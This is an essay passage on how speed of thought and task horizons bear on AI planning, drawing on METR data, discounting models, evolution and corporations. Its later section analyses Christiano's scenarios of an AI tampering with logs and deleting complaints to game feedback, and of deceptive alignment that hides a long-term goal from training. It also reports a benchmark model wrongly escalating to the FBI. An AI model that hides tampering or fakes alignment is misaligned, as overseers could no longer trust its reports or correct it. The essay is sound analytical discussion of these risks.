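The tasks may also not resemble real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points to differences that METR itself lists. A computer can score every task, no task involves working with or against anyone else, and a single mistake has severe consequences in only a few. A manager negotiating a contract has none of these advantages, and may not find out for years whether the contract was a good one.

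New results from METR, published in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), address some of these problems. METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgment, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, puts the best models' time horizon at about a working week, doubling every 3.6 months. The models did much worse on the judgment tasks. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

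This fits Barak and Edelman's expectation that AI would be strongest where someone can quickly check the result. Since they wrote, trial-and-error training has succeeded well beyond games, but mostly in coding and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. But judging a philosophical argument doesn't take long, so the weak results there may have more to do with the lack of a clear answer than with a long time horizon.

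Records of real work give shorter horizons than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete its own research tasks without help.

| Human time needed | Estimated success, March 2026 | Estimated success, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 percent | 46 percent |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 percent | 35 percent |

A system with the horizon of about a week that METR reports should succeed at most four-hour jobs, but OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of them. Success also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing some of the code that runs finished models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data like this to argue that horizons on real work are far shorter than METR's and growing more slowly. The claim that they are shorter seems well supported, but the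 claim about slower growth is less certain, since success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

### A constant risk of failure

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an AI system has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of human work. Its chance of finishing a task then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, like the decay of a radioactive material:

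p = (1/2)^(t/h)

With a 50 percent horizon h of 16 hours, the risk is about 4.2 percent per hour of human work. The model then predicts the following:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 16 hours |
| 80 percent | 5 hours 9 minutes |
| 90 percent | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| 99 percent | 14 minutes |

The system would finish a 40-hour task about 18 percent of the time and a 160-hour task about once in a thousand attempts. To have an even chance of finishing the 160-hour task, it would have to cut its risk of failure per hour of work to a tenth of its current level. Thinking faster would help only if the system used some of the extra time to catch its own mistakes, because the risk depends on the amount of work, not its speed.

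Ord's model predicts that the 80 percent horizon is always about a third of the 50 percent horizon. METR's figures from early 2026 match this for an old AI model but not for a new one.

| Model | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon predicted by Ord's model | 80 percent horizon measured by METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36 seconds | 12 seconds | 10 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 77 seconds | 37 seconds |
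| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.5 hours | 4 hours 40 minutes | 63 minutes |

Claude Opus 4.6 failed more of the short tasks than a constant hourly risk of failure would imply, but did better on the long ones than those failures would suggest. This is likely because tasks differ in kind as well as in length. A model that is very good at rewriting code but poor at reading diagrams may finish a two-day rewrite and fail at a twenty-minute diagram task, so a single failure rate per hour describes its performance badly.

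### Forecasts and simulated businesses

Forecasting tests measure something closer to foresight. On ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people and models give probabilities for future events. The benchmark uses the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, and adjusts it for question difficulty. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25 before adjustment. In October 2025 the institute reported that superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records, scored 0.081 and the best language model scored 0.101. It projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026. In the summer of 2025, a system from the start-up Mantic came eighth in a public contest run by the forecasting website Metaculus, ahead of hundreds of human entrants.

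The Metaculus questions had to resolve within months, and much of the early evidence from ForecastBench also comes from questions that resolved quickly, so these results are weak evidence of how well AI can forecast the next decade. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that political experts' accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. An AI system could match the best human forecasters over three months and still do little better than chance over five years. A fast mind could write a million ten-year forecasts in an afternoon, but researchers would have to wait ten years to score them. They can test a system on past events instead, but only if they can be sure its training data did not include the outcomes.

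Simulated businesses test whether a system can keep working sensibly for a long time. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave language models 500 dollars and a simulated vending machine. The models had to order stock, set prices and pay a fee of two dollars a day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, finished with about 2,200 dollars on average, compared with 844 for the one person who tried it, but its worst run ended with less than it started with. In one run, the model treated a delivery as complete when it had not arrived, concluded that the business had failed and tried to report the daily fee to the FBI.

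Andon Labs, the company behind the test, later released a harder version that lasts a simulated year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 survived the simulated year and made about 8,000 dollars, but Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about 63,000.

Running a vending machine for a year takes hundreds of small decisions and very little foresight. The owner can count the remaining cans and order more, much as the kalah program made one short plan after another. The difficult part is avoiding a serious mistake on any one day. The simulated year also ends as soon as the model has made its decisions, whereas a real machine would take a year to sell the same drinks.

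### Long tasks without foresight

A long task horizon shows that a system can complete a large amount of work, but not that it can predict the distant future. Porting a program to a new language might take a skilled person a month, but every fact the system needs is already in the code, and the task doesn't depend on future events. Estimating next year's wheat price might take an expert only twenty minutes, but the estimate can't be checked for a year. A model's task horizon can therefore double without its forecast horizon getting any longer.

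A system's goal horizon depends on which outcomes it values and how much it discounts later ones, and METR's tests don't measure either. A model can finish a month-long software port without valuing anything that happens after the port passes its tests. A much simpler program that waters a seedling every morning could be part of a plan to grow a forest, but the century-long goal would belong to the person who wrote the program. A system that never manages more than an hour's work at a time could still have a goal a century away, and might pursue it through thousands of short jobs.

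## Whether faster minds are less patient

Someone who would be equally happy with 99 dollars today or 100 dollars in a year discounts the future at about 1 percent a year. Whether that year is calendar time or subjective time hardly matters for a person, but it matters a great deal for a mind with k = 1,000, for which each calendar year contains a thousand subjective years.

### Which clock the discounting follows

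If a mind discounts at a rate r per subjective year, a reward that is t calendar years away keeps this share of its value:

share kept = e^(−r × k × t)

Its discount rate per calendar year is therefore k × r. The table shows what happens at r = 1 percent.

| k | Value kept by a reward one calendar year away | Calendar time in which a reward loses half its value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 percent | 69 years |
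| 30 | 74 percent | 2.3 years |
| 1,000 | 0.005 percent | 25 days |
| 1,000,000 | practically nothing | 36 minutes |

If the mind discounts by 1 percent per calendar year instead, the reward keeps 99 percent of its value in every row. If it doesn't discount at all, speed makes no difference either.

Whether a mind should discount by subjective or calendar time depends on why it discounts. If it simply dislikes waiting, subjective time seems the natural choice. If it discounts because a flood might destroy its data centre, calendar time is the right choice, since thinking faster doesn't make floods more frequent. Other risks come from thinking itself, so they build up over subjective time. Suppose a mind has a 0.1 percent chance of changing its goals in each subjective year. At k = 1,000, it has only a 37 percent chance of still having the same goals after one calendar year, so it has good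 reason not to start a project that would take ten calendar years.

A mind that can pause can avoid its own impatience. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, point out that only the waiting time such a mind experiences would matter to it. If it stops thinking until the reward arrives, it experiences no wait, and the reward keeps its full value. This works only if the mind loses nothing important while paused.

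The choice between subjective and calendar time would also matter to anyone who built a planning horizon into an AI. According to *Against Discount Rates*, some would-be AI designers who can't get their mathematics to work for an infinite future propose cutting off the AI's planning horizon after a thousand years. At k = 1,000, a thousand subjective years is one calendar year, while a thousand calendar years is a million subjective years.

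An agent that can rewrite itself may change the cutoff its designer set. A commenter on the essay imagines such an agent counting benefits in full for the next year, at half their value for the rest of a hundred-year window, and not at all after that. The window would normally move forward as time passed, but the agent would want to fix it at its present dates. Otherwise, its later self would spend resources on years that it doesn't care about now.

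### Civilisations that turn inward

Jacob Cannell argued that very fast civilisations would lose interest in space. At k = 1,000,000, light covers only 300 metres per subjective second, about the speed of a jet airliner. At k = 1,000,000,000, it covers 30 centimetres, slower than walking pace. The nearest star beyond the Sun is a little over four light-years away, so even a message would take about four million subjective years to arrive in the first case and four billion in the second.

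Cannell's argument is mainly about opportunity cost. Humanity could perhaps send an expedition to a nearby star today, but it would get far more for its money by making better computer chips. Every improvement in chips packs more and faster thought into a small space, which makes the stars feel further away to the minds running on them and an expedition less worthwhile. Cannell thought this might never change, and that astronomers might see no sign of other civilisations because those civilisations all stay at home, growing smaller and faster.

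This assumes that the minds value results that come soon in subjective time. But on that assumption, investing in chips looks bad as well. Cannell imagines a new generation of hardware arriving every eight hours, thanks to some marvel of manufacturing, and works out that each would still take about a million subjective years at k = 1,000,000,000. A civilisation too impatient for the stars would probably be too impatient for that. (At a tenth of the speed of light, the voyage does take about 46,000 times longer.)

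Several of Cannell's readers thought he had given machines a human kind of boredom. One argued that a mind living a million times longer should be able to tolerate a million times more waiting. A voyage of 4.2 light-years at a tenth of the speed of light takes about 42 years. At a speedup of k = 1,000,000, that is 42 million subjective years, or about 4 percent of a life of a billion subjective years. Another reader said that if he got bored watching a bullet cross a room, he would go to sleep for a few milliseconds. A third proposed that a machine's discount rate should depend on how long it expects to last and how far ahead it can predict, not directly on its speed.

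The strongest objection is that a few exceptions could expand even if most fast minds didn't want to. Cannell expects communication delays to split a fast civilisation into a huge number of separate cultures. If there were a million of them, each with an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of wanting to expand, the chance that none would want to is about 0.005 percent. Those that did could claim the resources the others had ignored. Cannell may still be right about how most fast minds would spend their time, but that isn't enough to explain why we see no signs of alien civilisations.

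An expedition also doesn't need a fast crew. An emulation that runs a thousand times slower than a person, which Hanson calls a milli-em, would experience the 42-year voyage as about 15 days.

### Saving and lending between fast and slow minds

Patience would matter every day in the economy of Hanson's society of emulations, or ems. On The Jim Rutt Show, he roughly estimated that this economy would double every month, compared with every 15 years or so today, and that ems would run about a thousand times faster than people. A month would then be about 83 subjective years for a typical em, and the economy would grow about 0.8 percent per subjective year, compared with 4.6 percent a year in ours. Growth that looked like a wild boom to a human observer would therefore seem rather sluggish to an em running at that speed.

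Interest rates would look just as different from the two sides. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), writing about what financial markets reveal about AI forecasts, explain that real interest rates reflect both impatience and expected growth. In the standard formula,

interest rate = discount rate + σ × growth rate

where σ measures how quickly extra income loses its value to people as they get richer. If σ is 1 and ems are not impatient at all, the interest rate is about 0.8 percent per subjective year, or more than 800 percent per calendar year before compounding. An enormous interest rate by the calendar would therefore not show that fast minds were impatient, since growth alone could produce it.

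If ems do discount by subjective time, their speed affects who saves. A dollar invested at the economy's growth rate becomes 4,096 dollars after a calendar year of monthly doublings. To an em with k = 1,000 that discounts at 1 percent per subjective year, those future 4,096 dollars are worth only about 19 cents today, so it would rather spend the dollar. To an em with k = 100 and the same discount rate, they are worth about 1,500 dollars. Slow ems would therefore tend to lend to fast ones. These loans might be hard to manage, because an em with k = 1,000 could complete a career and go bankrupt within five weeks, before a much slower lender had assessed its application. Lenders might need a chain of intermediaries at speeds in between.

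In *Long Views Are Coming*, Hanson suggests putting slower ems in charge of long-term decisions, because they would naturally take longer views. A project that lasts a century takes 100,000 subjective years for a kilo-em and about five weeks for a milli-em. But one subjective day for the milli-em takes almost three calendar years. In that time, an economy that doubled every month would become more than eight billion times larger, if it could keep growing for so long. A milli-em could set general rules or guard a reserve fund but could hardly run a business.

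Whether slower ems "naturally" take longer views also depends on how they discount the future. They do if they discount by subjective time. If they discount by calendar time, as someone worried about war might, slowing them down doesn't lengthen their planning horizon. Hanson remarks that even immortals can put the short run first.

### Whether competition rewards long views

The main argument of *Long Views Are Coming* is about competition, and it applies to minds of any speed. Hanson describes history as a contest among genes, cultures and other units to control the distant future, but one in which they have nearly always acted for the short term. Predators plan for part of a chase, farmers learned to plan for a year, and organisations now manage modest plans of a few years. If competition continues for long enough, he expects it to produce units that care about the distant future and can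 plan for it, and these units eventually to dominate. He calls the beginning of their dominance "Long View Day".

Competition between investors could favor patient minds. Suppose two funds in the em economy start with equal assets and earn the same returns, and their managers run at k = 1,000. One pays out 1 percent of its assets each subjective year and the other half a percent. After one calendar year, the second fund is about 150 times larger. The first fund soon hardly matters, so investment becomes more patient overall even if the first manager never changes. A high speed ratio could therefore bring Long View Day sooner by the calendar, even if it made the average mind more impatient at first.

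This argument requires that some minds value the distant future, whereas Cannell's makes an assumption about what a typical mind values. It also requires that those minds' plans work well enough to give them an advantage, which is harder to satisfy because the limits on prediction apply to patient minds too. Hanson thinks a lack of accountability is a large part of the problem. Someone whose five-year plan fails may lose their job, while someone who writes a fifty-year plan can have a comfortable career and retire before anyone finds out whether it worked. He proposes prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes, as one remedy, but admits that long-term markets have had little testing.

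He restated the prediction two years later in *Abstract Views Are Coming*, again on condition that competition continues for long enough, which leaves the date open. Where circumstances keep changing, a unit that grows fast and takes whatever is available may beat one that saves for a distant future, as weeds take over newly cleared ground long before trees do. The example of the two funds excludes this possibility because it gives both the same returns.

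### Thinking ever more slowly

A mind that wants as much subjective time as possible, and doesn't care when it comes, may do best to think slowly. In *Time Without End*, the physicist Freeman Dyson (1979) asked whether life could continue forever on a limited store of energy in a universe that keeps expanding and cooling.

Freeman Dyson assumed that a living thing could take a colder form in which everything happened at a speed proportional to its temperature. At half the temperature, a subjective year would take twice as long. Each step would also use half the energy, so the whole subjective year would use half the energy over twice the time, which is a quarter of the power.

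Cooling alone doesn't work forever. The heat a creature produces falls with the square of its temperature, but the most it can radiate into space falls with the cube, so below some temperature it can't get rid of its heat fast enough. It would have to stay above that temperature and keep using energy at a steady rate, so its store of energy would run out.

Dyson's solution was hibernation. The creature thinks for a while and then sleeps while its radiator continues to give off heat. As the universe ages, the creature becomes colder and spends a smaller share of its time awake. In his worked example, both its temperature and the share of time it spends awake fall in proportion to the age of the universe raised to the power −3/8. The table shows this for a society that starts at human speed and body temperature.

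| Age of the universe, compared with today | Temperature | Share of time awake | Average k | Subjective time lived since today, in present ages of the universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 K | 100 percent | 1 | 0 |
| 16 times | 106 K | 35 percent | 1/8 | 4 |
| 10,000 times | 9.5 K | 3 percent | 1/1,000 | 36 |
| 100 million times | 0.3 K | 0.1 percent | 1/1,000,000 | 396 |

The last column grows without limit, but the total energy used over all time is finite. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as present-day humanity would use about as much energy in total as the Sun gives off in eight hours.

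The scheme appeals only to a mind that values late thoughts as much as early ones. At a discount rate of 1 percent per subjective year, the first 500 subjective years contain more than 99 percent of the value of an infinite life. Dyson thought immortality would hardly be worthwhile if one had to keep erasing old memories to make room for new ones, so he proposed storing information in measurements that could become ever more precise, such as the angle between two stars.

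Dyson openly assumed that consciousness depends on the structure of a brain and not on its material, that protons never decay, and that the universe goes on cooling for ever. The last assumption now looks wrong. Sandberg and colleagues cite a critique of his hibernation scheme by the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman (2000), who pointed out that in a universe like Dyson's, everything eventually loses thermal contact with the background radiation left over from the Big Bang.

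Astronomers now believe that the expansion of our universe is accelerating. Sandberg and colleagues explain that space in such a universe has a minimum temperature, about 2.7 × 10^-30 K. Erasing a bit therefore always takes some energy, and a civilisation with finite resources can erase only a finite number of bits. Reversible computing would make the resources last longer. A patient mind could still live for an extraordinarily long time by slowing down, but not for ever.

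### Sleeping until the universe is colder

Sandberg and colleagues offer another reason to wait. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit, known as Landauer's limit, is proportional to temperature. The background radiation is now at about 3 K and will reach its lowest possible temperature in about 1.4 trillion years, when a given amount of energy should allow around 10^30 times as many erasures. By their figures, the energy in the Earth's mass would then support more computation than all the matter in the observable universe could today. They suggest that advanced civilisations may have claimed their territory and become dormant until then, which would explain why nobody has seen them. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after animals that stay dormant through a hot summer.

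The civilisation would also think slowly after waking. If it filled a cluster of galaxies 50 million parsecs in radius, a message would take 326 million years to cross it. It would also get more computation from its energy by using it slowly, because its own waste heat warms it and raises the energy needed to erase each bit. Cutting its power to a ten-thousandth would let it perform ten times as much computation in total.

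The hypothesis assumes that a civilisation values the total amount of computation, or something that requires computation, almost regardless of when it happens. If the civilisation instead discounted exponentially by 1 percent per calendar year, it would wait no more than about 6,900 years for a reward 10^30 times as large. To wait 1.4 trillion years, it would need a discount rate below about five billionths of one percent a year and a similarly small annual risk of losing everything.

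Sandberg and colleagues give several reasons to expect such patience. A mature civilisation may have removed most threats to its survival and have little left to learn from the present universe. Only patient civilisations are likely to complete projects on this scale. Most importantly, a civilisation that pauses experiences the trillion years as an instant. But the hypothesis also requires very good coordination, because all members have to agree to pause, and guards that can protect the sleepers' resources.

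Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the thermodynamic argument for waiting. Erasing a bit means moving some disorder elsewhere, and Sandberg and colleagues assume that it has to go into the background radiation. But the universe is full of objects at different temperatures. An engine running between a hot object and a cold one can power the erasures and put the disorder into the colder object, until the two temperatures are equal. Each erased bit uses up one bit of order, however warm the background is, so waiting doesn't reduce the amount needed.

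Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilisation has no reason to sleep until it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every such difference. Until then, even a perfectly patient civilisation should be busy, because the matter it does not control is constantly losing order. They add that their model of the universe is crude and that a more realistic one might change the conclusion for the very distant future. Their objection still seems decisive for the present era, since it does not dispute the goal of maximum computation and shows that sleeping now is a poor way to achieve it.

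Their comment still leaves a reason to think slowly, because even a reversible computer wastes more order, through a kind of friction, the faster it runs. Running slowly, however, gives errors more time to build up. If an operation lasts τ seconds, with friction wasting a/τ of order and errors wasting b × τ, the total waste is lowest when τ = √(a/b). A patient mind limited by its store of order would run at that pace, which could be far slower than its hardware allows. A mind limited by its hardware instead would have to run faster to get the same amount of thinking done.

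## Whether slow or short-sighted systems can have large effects

Dyson's hibernating creatures think slowly but look very far ahead. Natural selection is also slow but has no foresight, and it has still transformed the surface of the Earth. More than two billion years ago, microbes called cyanobacteria began to release oxygen through photosynthesis. According to *The chitin raft hypothesis for the colonization of the open ocean* (2025), geology played a part, but photosynthesis and the long-term burial of the carbon it captured ultimately drove the rise of atmospheric oxygen. Animals can breathe as a result.

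The speed-of-thought assumption doesn't strictly imply that slow systems achieve little, but anyone who accepts it can easily come to think so.

### How slow natural selection is

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, calculates how long a helpful mutation takes to spread. If its carriers have 1 + s times as many children as other members of a population of size N, then on average

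generations needed to reach everyone = 2 ln(N) ÷ s

A mutation with a 3 percent advantage, which is large for a mutation, takes 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. At 25 years a generation, that is about 19,000 years. Bacteria that divide six or seven times a day would need about four months.

Most helpful mutations disappear by chance while they are still rare. Yudkowsky puts the probability of surviving this stage at twice the mutation's fitness advantage, or 6 percent for a 3 percent advantage. A reader commenting on a later rerun of the essay points out that this formula holds only for small advantages and very large populations. The fuller formula gives 5.8 percent here, which is nearly the same.

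Mutations that depend on one another take longer still to spread. Suppose mutation B gives a 5 percent advantage, but only to animals that already have mutation A. While one animal in a hundred has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05 percent, and its chance of spreading is one in a thousand. In practice, B spreads only after A is common. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a programmer, who can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. At a thousand generations per part and 25 years per generation, natural selection would take 2.5 million years.

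### What made up for the lack of speed

Good mutations appear sooner in a large population. In Yudkowsky's example, cells miscopy each letter of DNA about once in a hundred million times, so a given mutation appears about once every hundred generations in a population of a million. If each occurrence has a 6 percent chance of spreading, the average wait for one that does is about 1,700 generations. The table extends his figures to larger populations.

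| Population | Generations until the mutation catches on | Generations to spread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,700 | 920 | 2,600 |
| 100 million | 17 | 1,230 | 1,250 |
| 10 billion | less than 1 | 1,540 | 1,540 |

Making the population a hundred times larger halves the total time, because a good mutation appears sooner. Making it a hundred times larger again slightly lengthens the total time, because there is almost no wait for the mutation left to remove and it has to spread through more of the population.

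Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell (2015) estimate in *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* that living things together process more than 10^24 letters of DNA a second. Counting each letter as one operation, that equals the arithmetic operations of a billion H100 chips. But the comparison overstates how much searching evolution does, because the estimate is based on how fast cells read their DNA, and they do most of that reading to stay alive.

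Large numbers and long periods of time would have achieved little if each success had been lost. Before life began, a star that burned for unusually long did not pass on whatever made it last, so the next star gained nothing from it. *The First World Takeover*, another of Yudkowsky's essays (2008), argues that the first molecules able to copy themselves changed this. Copying with errors was a poor way to find improvements, but some errors produced molecules that copied themselves better, and later copies were made from those.

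Biologists can watch gains build up in this way. In *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, Lenski (2017) describes an experiment he began in 1988 with twelve populations of *E. coli* bacteria. Every day his laboratory moves 1 percent of each population to a fresh flask, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold in about 6.7 generations. It also freezes samples from time to time so it can restart a population after an accident. An analysis cited in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* found that the bacteria were still improving over 50,000 generations, with no sign of a maximum. *Microbial Experimental Evolution* reports that some also evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical in the flasks for another purpose.

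"Improving" here means winning against the ancestors in the same flask. *The stagnation paradox* warns that this doesn't mean the newer bacteria grow better alone, and quotes a finding that evolved populations grown separately produce fewer cells than the ancestor did. A long series of retained gains can therefore do nothing but help a population beat its competitors, leaving its total effect on its surroundings much the same. Oxygen was a huge exception, because cyanobacteria released it as waste whether or not it helped them compete.

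Natural selection's lack of foresight also has one advantage. A faulty model can't mislead it the way a faulty theory of neutron stars misled Egan's citizens, because every trial happens in the real world. Selection works "only by depending on the actual consequences", as Yudkowsky writes in *Thou Art Godshatter*. *Evolution is dumb and slow, right?*, a post on the EA Forum, similarly objects to the usual comparison with computer algorithms because evolution is a physical process, not just code inside a machine. But each trial takes a lifetime, and selection can't keep a harmful change just because it would become useful two steps later.

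Random trials become more attractive when each one is quick. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that the same blind method might be worthwhile on a computer, where 768 one-second rounds would take about 13 minutes. Yudkowsky replied that such programs can handle small designs but fail on larger ones, because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially, as it did for the safe with extra switches.

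### Companies and states as "slow AIs"

Companies have more foresight than natural selection, but they think no faster than the people in them. In his talk *Dude, you broke the future!*, the science fiction writer Charles Stross (2018) calls them "very old, very slow AIs". A company is an artificial person in law. It can pursue its goals for longer than any employee stays, and it can replace its workers, and even its chief executive, much as a body replaces cells. Every company needs money to survive, so companies with very different products all pursue revenue, sometimes by lobbying to change the rules.

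Stross's main example is the car. Car makers, oil firms, road builders and insurers together reshaped towns, laws and foreign policy, and road accidents kill about 1.25 million people a year. New roads made cars more useful, and more cars strengthened the case for new roads, so the effects could add up over a century even if the companies planned only a few years ahead. According to Boing Boing (2017), the writer Ted Chiang also regards companies as slow AIs.

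Yudkowsky replies that a company is not a superintelligence. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* argues that a company the size of Microsoft would have lost to the world champion at Go in 2010, because it could have hired a very strong player but would not have played much better than that person. Boeing, by contrast, can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers, because thousands of people can work on different parts. *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?*, based on a video by Robert Miles, makes the same point with StarCraft, in which a team of fairly good players sharing one army loses to a single excellent player. Arbital's article adds that company strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, and that companies often choose worse strategies than their smartest employee would.

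This is a good reply to anyone who thinks companies already show how well a superintelligence would think. It is a weaker reply to Stross, whose point is about effects. The car industry changed most of the world's cities, even though it may never have planned better than its best manager could. Much of a large organisation's work can also be divided among people. In an example from AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one, without any of them being a better therapist.

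States can also keep up a task for generations. About a quarter of the Netherlands lies below sea level, and the Dutch have kept such land dry for centuries. Some of the local water boards that look after it date from the Middle Ages. Most of the work is inspecting, pumping and repairing, and an official who thinks only about the next winter can do it well, because the dykes and the records of past floods are already there.

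An organisation's results can last longer than the organisation itself. Stross says a typical large US company lasted about 60 years in the 1950s and now lasts less than 20. But a participant in *What is the relevance of profit per employee*, a forum discussion of how powerful organisations are, points out that other firms can buy the pieces of a defunct company, and that its expertise can easily outlast it.

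### A hundred thousand slow minds or one fast one

Suppose a company can run either 100,000 copies of an AI at human speed or one copy at k = 100,000. Both options provide 100,000 subjective years of thinking per calendar year. The table compares the two options on three jobs, assuming the AI runs without breaks.

| Job | 100,000 copies at k = 1 | One copy at k = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Check 100,000 contracts, 8 hours each | 8 hours | 8 hours |
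| Prove a theorem in 1,000 steps, 8 hours each, every step building on the last | 333 days | 5 minutes |
| Interview 100,000 people by telephone, 10 minutes each | 10 minutes | 10 minutes, or 1.9 years with one line |

The fast copy and the slow copies both finish the full set of contracts at the end of the day, but the fast copy finishes its first one in 0.3 seconds, while the slow copies finish none until the end. Only one slow copy can work on the theorem at a time, so the other 99,999 wait. In the interviews, the fast copy has plenty of time to think of its next question for each person, but it needs 100,000 lines because people still talk at the usual speed.

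Good organisation can bring the slow copies closer to the fast one's speed. Suppose each step of the proof has 480 possible approaches, and a slow copy takes a minute to test each one, or eight hours for all of them. If 480 copies test one approach each, a step takes a minute and the whole proof takes about 17 hours. If the first 900 steps are already stored in a library, a single slow copy can finish the rest in 33 days, and 480 copies can finish in under two hours.

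A commenter on AISafety.info's article about corporations sees no reason why human-level minds, organised cleverly enough, could not match even a speed superintelligence. The example of corporations supports this only for tasks that can be divided among many people.

The slow copies are harder to stop than the fast mind. A power cut at its data centre halts the fast mind completely, whereas copies spread evenly over a hundred sites lose 1 percent of their capacity if one site loses power. AI systems already work in large groups, and incident reports from 2026 describe many separate agents pooling their work.

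### How short tasks could produce long-term goals

Barak and Edelman thought that training AI on short tasks was unlikely to give it long-term goals. In his reply, Christiano agreed that AI would probably have its greatest advantage in short, well-defined tasks. He also thought that developers could postpone the danger significantly, though not indefinitely, by deliberately keeping to such tasks. But he described two ways that training on short tasks could still produce a system with long-term goals.

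In one scenario, a company trains an AI to write software. The company can judge the code by reading it and asking for explanations, or by running it and seeing how users react in the first hour. It usually learns more by running the code, so competition favours that method. But this method also rewards code that makes the first hour look good by altering logs or deleting complaints. A month later, the company notices that users have not come back, finds the tampering and adds these cases to the training as examples of what to avoid.

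The AI may then learn not to tamper, or it may learn only to avoid tampering that someone would discover within a month. In the second case, a system built for one-hour tasks now takes into account what happens over a month. If the company later catches subtler tampering after a year and trains against that too, the period can lengthen again. Christiano compares this to overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training examples instead of the general lesson.

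The same thing can happen by selection. Suppose a company has a hundred systems, of which 95 care only about the next hour and five care about the distant future. The 95 tamper whenever doing so benefits them within the hour, and the company eventually discards them. The five hold back because they would lose by being caught. The company unintentionally ends up with only far-sighted systems.

Christiano's other route is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training for the sake of a different goal. Suppose training happens to produce an AI that wants as many greenhouses as possible in 2100. If it performs badly, further training will change it, and the future AI will no longer care about greenhouses, so its best plan for now is to do its assigned tasks well. The same reasoning applies to almost any long-term goal. But a short-term goal leads to good performance only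 if it closely matches what the training rewards. Behavioural tests can't easily distinguish the two kinds of system, because both do what the tests reward.

Neither route requires unusual foresight. The greenhouse AI could be worse than people at planning for 2100 and still see that it should pass tomorrow's test. The software AI could hide its tampering using only its programming skill. If Christiano is right, Barak and Edelman could be correct about the limits of long-term planning and still be wrong to expect short-term training to keep AI safe.

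He was fairly tentative about both. He "wildly" guessed a 40 percent chance that the training methods of the time would lead to a significant tampering problem. He gave about a 25 percent chance that deceptive alignment would become serious soon enough to matter and would resist simple fixes.

Edelman, speaking for himself, doubted that companies would let the first problem grow. For it to grow, the tampering would have to stay almost perfectly hidden, and he expected some of its effects to come to light and alarm people. He also thought much of the harm would fall on the company using the AI, as it does when a firm employs a dishonest accountant, so it would have good reason to spend money on prevention. Another reader replied that a company might train away only the failures it could see, and compared this to the overuse of antibiotics.

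Edelman's argument seems strongest for harm that reaches the company quickly, such as a lost customer. It seems weaker for harm that falls on other people or stays hidden for ten years, since the company has less reason to look for it and no examples to train on. Christiano also worried that companies would quickly train away any tampering frequent enough to hurt profits, which could teach an AI to hide it for longer.

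Edelman agreed that deceptive alignment was plausible but thought nobody could yet predict which goals training would favour. He suggested that developers might be able to keep an AI's goals in a separate part of the system and push that part towards the short term. He also argued that deception would have to arise extremely consistently to refute his and Barak's position, since occasional cases would leave plenty of honest systems. Christiano accepted that occasional deception would be much less dangerous. But he pointed out that people might not know which systems were honest, and might even prefer the deceptive ones if the honest ones kept tampering with their feedback.

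### When slowness or a short horizon limits influence

Natural selection works the same way in dodos and bacteria, but bacteria have done much better against people because they evolve faster than people respond. Dutch sailors landed on Mauritius in 1598, and the dodo was extinct within about a century. Even if the birds had bred a new generation every year, a hundred generations would have been far too few for a mutation with a 3 percent advantage to spread. Bacteria can become resistant to a new antibiotic within a few years of its use, while developing another typically takes ten years or more.

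Companies that are slow compared with computers can still be faster than their regulators. Stross gives the example of Uber, which had operated for eight years and spread around the world before Europe's highest court ruled that it was a taxi service. The European rule on website cookies arrived in 2011, when websites already had other ways of tracking people. Companies have no such lead over one another. According to Arbital's article, their rivals, customers and governments consist of people who think just as fast, which is one reason no company has taken over the world. Trading and computer games are extreme cases, where even a slight lead in speed can decide the result.

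Slow systems also have little influence if they lose what they gain. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that a generation of animals goes through many billions of steps of learning, and that nearly all of it disappears when they die, leaving only a slight change in their genes. A hundred successive gains of 3 percent multiply to a 19-fold improvement if each one lasts, but never amount to more than 3 percent if each one vanishes before the next. A language model with fixed weights loses what it learns in much the same way if its operator deletes its notes after every job. Letting it keep a shared file of notes could increase its influence more than making it twice as fast would.

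Outside correction can restrain even a large and persistent system. Stross credits regulation with much of the improvement in car safety since the 1950s, when seat belts were not standard. Law also works on companies because it can reach the people inside them. Arbital's article gives the example of a manager who has a rival's chief executive killed. The company might benefit, but the manager would face prison and receive only part of the gain. An AI pursuing its own goal has no such manager for the law to deter. Correction can fail with companies too, when an industry captures its regulator. Stross complains that a former lawyer for the telephone company Verizon was running the agency that regulates it.

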